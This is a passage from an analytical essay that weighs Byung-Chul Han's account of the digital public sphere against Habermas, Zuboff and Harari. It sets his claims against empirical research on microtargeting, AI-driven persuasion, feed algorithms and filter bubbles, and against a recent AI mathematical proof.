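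In a 2020 interview that Han quotes, Habermas admitted that he did not know what in the digital world could replace the large public spheres that had existed since the eighteenth century. Han reads this as perplexity and imagines the dataists offering big data as the replacement. In a 2022 article, Habermas gives a more modest answer, which is to preserve the old media and impose duties on the new ones.

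### What people must share in order to argue

Habermas and Han describe the digital public sphere in many of the same ways. Both see the public breaking into fragments and fear that people will lose a common world of facts. Habermas writes that no child could grow up without clinical symptoms in a world where nobody could tell fake news from true news. Both also discuss the self-display that social media encourage, which is near the centre of Han's account but matters less to Habermas than the closed circles.

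Han and Habermas disagree about what citizens need to have in common. Han thinks that a society that loses its shared traditions also loses the basis on which people can argue. Habermas concludes nearly the opposite, that the more ways of life vary within a country, the less its citizens can count on agreeing in advance and the more they need public argument to make up for it. In his view, they must accept the constitution and treat their adversaries as opponents instead of enemies. Beyond that, he describes them as strangers who want to remain strangers to one another.

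Habermas is more convincing here. The air monitor would have recorded the same thing whether or not the mother and the shopkeeper shared a religion. Han also makes Habermas more peaceable than he is, by presenting agreement as something that removes ambivalence and holds society together. In 2022 Habermas called such a consensus unattainable and said that democracy consists of "a tide of dissent". But Han's tribes remain a problem for him, because people who regard all outsiders as enemies have given up even the little that he asks them to share. Habermas recognises this. He says that arguments cannot bridge the gap between other citizens and those who rail against the "system parties" and believe they alone know the truth.

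### Learning to write, and liability

Han sees digitalisation as an ending, while Habermas thinks it is still at an early stage. After comparing it with printing, Habermas asks, "But how long did it take until everyone was able to read?" He thinks people have to learn to be authors, and that those who take the role seriously become more aware of what they don't know. The comparison is less comforting than it sounds, because mass literacy took centuries and needed schools. Habermas names no equivalent of schools for teaching authors, and platform companies earn money from whatever holds attention, whether or not anyone learns.

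Habermas does not rely on learning alone, however. He cites Zuboff once, on how platforms profit from the data their users leave behind, then turns to the effect on the press. Platforms compete with newspapers for advertising and offer news free of charge, so publishers lose income and cut jobs. The remaining journalists spend more time managing content and attention and less on research. Habermas starts from the newsroom that can no longer pay for its work, rather than from the person whose data a company takes, as Zuboff does.

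Habermas thinks platforms should be liable for the news they spread, even though they neither write nor edit it, just as the law obliges newspapers and broadcasters to correct false reports. He considers competition law the wrong tool for this because news is not a mere commodity. He expects that the quality press will soon need public money, and he calls it a constitutional imperative to maintain media that include everyone. A platform that gave up surveillance advertising would meet Zuboff's main demand, but Habermas would still object if it went on circulating false reports.

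Liability would give companies a reason to check what they circulate, but also to delete anything that might get them sued. They would then become the kind of editors their users had escaped, with less time for each item than a newspaper has. Liability would also do little about Habermas's main worry, which is closed circles of users. Such a circle can sustain itself on accurate reports that its members have selected, and they may take a compulsory correction as further proof that outsiders want to silence them.

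Han puts less faith in law. According to Suetzl, Han considers data protection laws irrelevant because people reveal themselves voluntarily. Suetzl responds with the example of East Germany, where the population was transparent to a government that was not. He argues that the important issue is who controls transparency, and a law could change that even if people kept posting as freely.

### The public that came before

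When Habermas died, the German writer Navid Kermani (2026), in *Zum Tod von Jürgen Habermas*, predicted that there would be no more public intellectuals like him, because the public in which almost all relevant voices took part no longer exists. Kermani had sensed growing political despair in Habermas's last years, but also unbroken trust in the force of argument. Habermas kept addressing that public almost to the end. According to Pensky (2026), in *Jürgen Habermas*, his last essay for general readers was a defence of European unity, which the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a national newspaper, printed in November 2025. A lecture he gave that month, which Social Europe published as *Can the EU Still Escape the Authoritarian Pull of the USA?* (2025), has the same theme.

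Pfetsch doubts that the older public was ever so unified, since many discordant publics existed before the platforms and the mass media hardly integrated them. Habermas has a partial answer, because he distinguishes an echo chamber from the counterpublics that social movements create. A movement for women's suffrage met separately and printed its own papers to change what everyone else was discussing, whereas the members of an echo chamber have stopped trying to reach anyone else. Another of Pfetsch's objections is harder to answer. Habermas never explains how closed circles online damage democratic decisions, or at what point citizens stop sharing the constitutional principles on which he relies. Without that explanation, it is hard to know what data would confirm his hypothesis.

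Susen (2023), in *A New Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere?*, accepts that the changes are large and in some respects unprecedented, but warns against overstating them because people in complex societies keep their capacity to criticise. This is a stronger argument against Han than against Habermas, who already assumes that users can learn. It isn't decisive, however, because people who rarely encounter objections have few occasions to use that capacity.

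The history also counts against Han's argument. The 1854 debate he admires was about whether slavery could spread into new territories. Enslaved people had no say in it, and no woman or black man in Illinois could vote on the outcome. An audience can sit through seven hours of speeches and still cheer only for its own party. Han quotes Habermas's description of the early reading public as mainly townspeople and the middle class, but he doesn't ask who was missing.

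Habermas concedes that public debate fell well short of democratic standards before digitalisation. He values the old public sphere partly for its promise to be open to all citizens equally. That promise was never kept, but excluded groups could appeal to it when they demanded entry. Han describes the old public as something people had and then lost, so the more people it excluded, the smaller the loss he mourns.

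## Han's method and the evidence for these claims

Han offers almost no figures for the decline he mourns, and he wouldn't consider them the right support for it. He argues that understanding infocracy requires a "phenomenology of information". Phenomenology is the philosophical study of how things appear in lived experience, as distinct from the measurement of causes and effects. Edmund Husserl founded it around 1900, and Martin Heidegger, the subject of Han's doctoral thesis, applied it to tools, moods and boredom.

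### Describing information from the inside

Suppose a woman is reading a long article about pensions when she gets a phone alert that a minister has resigned. The alert interests her because it is new. An hour later it no longer interests her, and another alert has arrived about who might take over. When she goes back to the article, she has lost track of its argument.

Han bases his claim that information crowds out argument on moments like this. He thinks nobody can linger on information, and that time breaks up into separate present moments that a story would have joined. He takes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann a distinction between rational behaviour, which means deciding for the long term, and intelligent behaviour, which means looking for whatever works now. People who are short of time fall back on the second, and Han thinks the information society leaves them time for little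 else.

A phenomenological description is usually tested by whether readers recognise the experience, and many will recognise this one. But the description also has to account for counterexamples, such as a person's blood group, which is information that stays useful for life. Han in effect defines information by the surprise it brings, so his account fits news alerts much better than the timetables and maps that people also read on their phones.

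In a 2021 interview, ArtReview's *Byung-Chul Han*, Han said that he practises philosophy as art, and asked why he should write a thousand pages if a haiku can express as much. "I say: It-is-so," he said, which creates an "evidence effect". The German *Evidenz* usually means obviousness rather than proof, so he is describing the moment when something strikes a reader as plainly true.

The interviewer objected that people had made similar complaints about the printing press and television, and that in Rome, where Han was staying, life still happened on the streets and over meals with friends. Han replied that people who meet mostly look at their smartphones, that they feel lonelier than ever, and that Rome is no different from New York or Seoul in this respect. A description of one person's experience cannot establish these claims about trends in three cities.

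### Correlations and reasons

Han gives a fuller argument against relying on data in *Psychopolitics*, where he responds to the journalist Chris Anderson's 2008 claim that large enough data sets would make theory unnecessary. An insurer, for example, might find that drivers who charge their phones overnight have fewer accidents, and could set prices by that pattern without knowing the reason for it. Han follows Hegel in ranking such correlations as the lowest kind of knowledge. A concept, in Hegel's sense, shows why things belong together. In *Byung-Chul Han’ın Yeni Medya Sosyolojisine Katkısı*, Çetin (2024) summarises Han's argument as being that big data makes the question "why" unnecessary and thinking unimportant.

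In *Theory as Narrative*, a chapter of his later book *The Crisis of Narration*, Han complains that big data replaces "why?" with "this-is-how-it-is". That is awkwardly close to the "It-is-so" he claims for his own sentences. He could reply that a good aphorism, unlike a correlation, makes a connection visible, but a reader who doesn't see the connection has no further steps in the argument to examine.

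The argument also does not apply to experiments. Researchers can learn what a change causes by changing one thing for randomly chosen people and comparing them with everyone else.

### What the other three rely on

Zuboff works from patents, company statements and interviews, including some with 52 data scientists at 19 companies. These sources are better evidence of what firms want to achieve than of whether they achieve it. Cory Doctorow argued in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that she accepts the industry's marketing claims too readily.

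Harari draws on several thousand years of history, which can show that authority has moved before but not that it is moving to algorithms now. Habermas has survey data on media use and is the most careful of the four about what his evidence can show, calling his inferences about the quality of public opinion "educated conjectures". Han states nearly everything as if it were a finding, so a reader can't tell which claims he would give up if the evidence contradicted them.

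### Critics and defenders

Sánchez Lorda (2026), in *Between Critique and Determinism*, praises Han's clarity but finds that the book offers no empirical evidence and leaves little room for people to resist. Sánchez Lorda contrasts Han with the sociologist Manuel Castells, who documented how protesters used the internet in the Arab Spring, Occupy Wall Street and the Spanish *Indignados* movement. Han doesn't discuss such cases, which count against his claim that online communities are incapable of political action.

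On one point, though, Sánchez Lorda's review makes Han more deterministic than he is. It presents the filter bubble as Han's own view, but Han describes it in order to reject it. In his account, digital tribes encounter unwelcome facts and ignore them, which at least means that people, rather than an algorithm, shut those facts out.

The Mars Review essay is much harsher. It criticizes Han for recycling a few themes across more than twenty books, "with tonal variation instead of critical development", and for leaving out the details. The reviewer has a political agenda, faulting Han for not discussing mass migration and "experimental vaccines", and repeatedly gets the title of *Infocracy* wrong. The complaint about detail is still fair, because Han writes in abstractions and seldom names anyone who could dispute them.

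The dispute over Han has been especially lively in Spanish. In December 2025 Iván Darío Ávila Gaitán attacked him in the Colombian edition of *Le Monde diplomatique* as a prize-winning philosopher who doesn't philosophise. Almeyda Sarmiento (2026) replied the following October in *Byung-Chul Han no tiene la culpa (de que lo queramos tanto)*, rejecting the division between "true" philosophers and mere popularisers. Almeyda Sarmiento reads Han's work as both a diagnosis of the present and a project of resistance to the power it analyses. That answers the charge of emptiness, but resistance also needs an accurate diagnosis, because years of guarding against psychological advertising are wasted if it barely works.

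A better defence is that average effects can't refute an account of experience. A trial might show that a feed leaves a thousand people's opinions unchanged on average, yet each of them could still find it harder to finish a book. Trials also compare groups who live in the same society. If smartphones have altered everyone's sense of time, both groups have changed, and comparing them won't reveal it. Han makes a version of this argument in *Psychopolitics*, where he says that statistics capture what is likely but not the singular event that changes history.

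This protects the woman with the pensions article, but not Han's claims that profiles influence voters below the level of consciousness or that bots shift the climate of opinion. Those claims are causal, and researchers have tested several of them.

### Cambridge Analytica and the persuasion trials

Han reports Cambridge Analytica's claim to hold psychological profiles of every adult in the United States. He calls the claim a boast, but then describes as fact how advertisements built on such profiles manipulate voters. He gives no source for any of this.

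He also writes, again without a source, that studies show a small percentage of bots is enough to turn the climate of opinion. He may have had in mind *Are Social Bots a Real Threat?* (2019) by Björn Ross and colleagues. They simulated a highly polarised network on a computer and found that bots making up 2 to 4 per cent of it could tip opinion in two cases out of three, but they did not observe real voters.

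Elizabeth Denham, then the UK Information Commissioner, reported to Parliament on Cambridge Analytica in October 2020. Her investigators found that the company and its parent had combined Facebook data with large amounts of personal data that anyone could buy, and had mostly used well-known methods. The companies' models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Staff also had doubts, and worried about the gap between the sales pitch and the work. Cambridge Analytica did misuse people's data, but it seems to have got far less power from it than it advertised.

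There is more evidence for Han's claim that a profile can predict someone better than a friend could. In *Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans* (2015), Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell studied 86,220 volunteers. Predictions from Facebook likes correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers to a personality questionnaire, compared with 0.49 for a friend's judgment. But a correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about a third of the variation between people, so Han goes too far in saying that a phone can be used to calculate its owner's personality precisely.

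Knowing someone's traits also doesn't guarantee being able to change their mind. In *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models* (2024), Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people. Messages tailored to the reader's personal details raised support for a position by 4.8 percentage points and untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

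Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) then ran a much larger test, published in *Science* as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Personalising the conversation added about half a point to the average shift in opinion, measured on a 100-point scale. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the average shift from 8.3 points to 10.6. The methods that persuaded best also tended to produce more false statements.

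Han expects feelings to persuade people more than arguments do, but in this study a dense supply of apparent arguments was more persuasive. He could point out that the participants had agreed to a conversation lasting several minutes, the kind of time he says feeds take away. That reply is reasonable, but it blames haste and gives psychological profiling only a small role.

Some studies have found larger effects. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts such as its opponent's age and politics, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81 per cent higher than with a human debater. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, found that choosing the best advertisement for each type of voter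 could beat other strategies by 70 per cent or more, mainly on one of the two issues they tested. Matching advertisements to more than one trait brought no further gain. Neither result required the deep psychological profiles that Han describes in his account of psychopolitics.

Outside the laboratory, Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied an $8.9 million digital campaign against Trump in *A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment*. Eight months of advertising had no detectable effect on overall turnout. It raised turnout among people leaning towards Joe Biden by 0.4 percentage points and lowered it among those leaning towards Trump by 0.3. Effects of this size could decide a close election, but they are much smaller than Han's picture of voters as cattle would suggest.

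These trials are weaker evidence against Zuboff's claim that companies shape behaviour, because her account of the business is compatible with tiny average effects, which can still be profitable for an advertiser. One of her own examples is the study by Robert Bond and colleagues (2012), *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization*. Facebook users who saw an election-day reminder with pictures of friends who had voted were about 0.4 per cent more likely to vote than users who saw no message. The researchers estimated that this produced 340,000 extra votes. Facebook needed only the ability to show a message to 61 million people at once, and no knowledge of anyone's inner life. Zuboff is right to worry about a company with that ability, but her language of knowing and tuning individuals makes its influence sound more personal than it is.

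### Filter bubbles and feeds

Eli Pariser, an American activist, argued in *The Filter Bubble* (2011) that search engines and feeds build a theory of each user and use it to show them what they will probably like, which narrows their world without their noticing. Han thinks this personalisation plays only a minimal part in the break-up of the public.

Andrew Guess and other academic researchers worked with Meta to test the idea around the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), they studied more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political material and more untrustworthy material, but their polarisation and political knowledge did not measurably change.

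Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tested the filter bubble idea more directly in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*. Around half of what a typical user saw came from like-minded sources. The researchers cut that material by about a third for some of the 23,377 users in the study and found no change in any of the eight attitudes they had chosen in advance to measure.

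The experiment fits Han's account better than Pariser's. It supports Habermas's idea of closed circles less than his readers might expect, since opening them a little changed nobody's views. But the experiment lasted only three months, which is short compared with years of habit. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also pointed out that Meta had adjusted its ranking around the election to hold back untrustworthy news, so the experiment did not test Facebook's usual feed.

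Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, give Han's claims less support. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Moving hostile and antidemocratic posts down made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and moving them up made people cooler by a similar amount. The researchers compare these shifts with roughly three years of change in American attitudes.

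Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, they report that people who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on issues such as the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Trump. Switching the ranking off did not reverse this. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. Hostility between the parties did not change significantly.

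So ranking can matter, though not quite in the way Pariser feared. In both experiments the effect came from what the feed promoted, which its owner can change. Zuboff, who looks for a company behind the technology, can explain this more easily than Han, who treats the medium itself as the ruler. Habermas also gets some support, because X's ranking demoted posts by traditional news organisations. But his main worry is that people stop seeing the national media as addressed to everyone, and shifts in party feeling or policy views don't measure that.

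Han's idea that digital power works by pleasing people is also open to question, because people can keep scrolling through things they dislike. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) found that Twitter's ranking promoted angry posts about political opponents, and that users did not prefer the political posts it selected for them.

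Han's explanation for closed minds also needs correcting. He says that attempts to persuade people whose beliefs have become their identity are bound to fail. For *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4, which responded to the evidence each of them gave. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. Most participants kept some of their belief, so Han is right that it is stubborn, but he is wrong that facts are useless against it.

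### Whether AI can think of something new

*Infocracy* also holds that AI computes instead of reasoning. Han argues this at more length in *Undinge* (2021), published in English as *Non-things*. A magazine published the opening of its chapter on AI in English as *the idiots revolution* (2023). There he writes that AI is "incapable of thinking" because it cannot get goosebumps. Han holds that thought begins when the world moves someone, before any concept is available. Later in the chapter, he adds that AI learns from the past and selects among options it already has, whereas thinking creates something altogether new.

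The claim about novelty has not held up. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about the limits of computation. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate answers is as hard as solving problems for which nobody knows a fast method. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged that the proof contains a completely new construction. A proof is also a chain of reasons that anyone can challenge line by line, and the proof checker Lean can verify a version of this one. That is hard to reconcile with the view that AI only finds correlations and can't explain why.

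Han could reply that "the new" means an event that changes how people understand the world, and that answering a question mathematicians had already asked does not qualify. But by that standard, most human mathematicians would never have had a new thought either.

The proof doesn't affect Han's separate claim about feeling, because the system may have found its construction without being moved by anything. If Han defines "thinking" to include being moved, no theorem could count against him, but his definition wouldn't establish any limit on what AI can discover.
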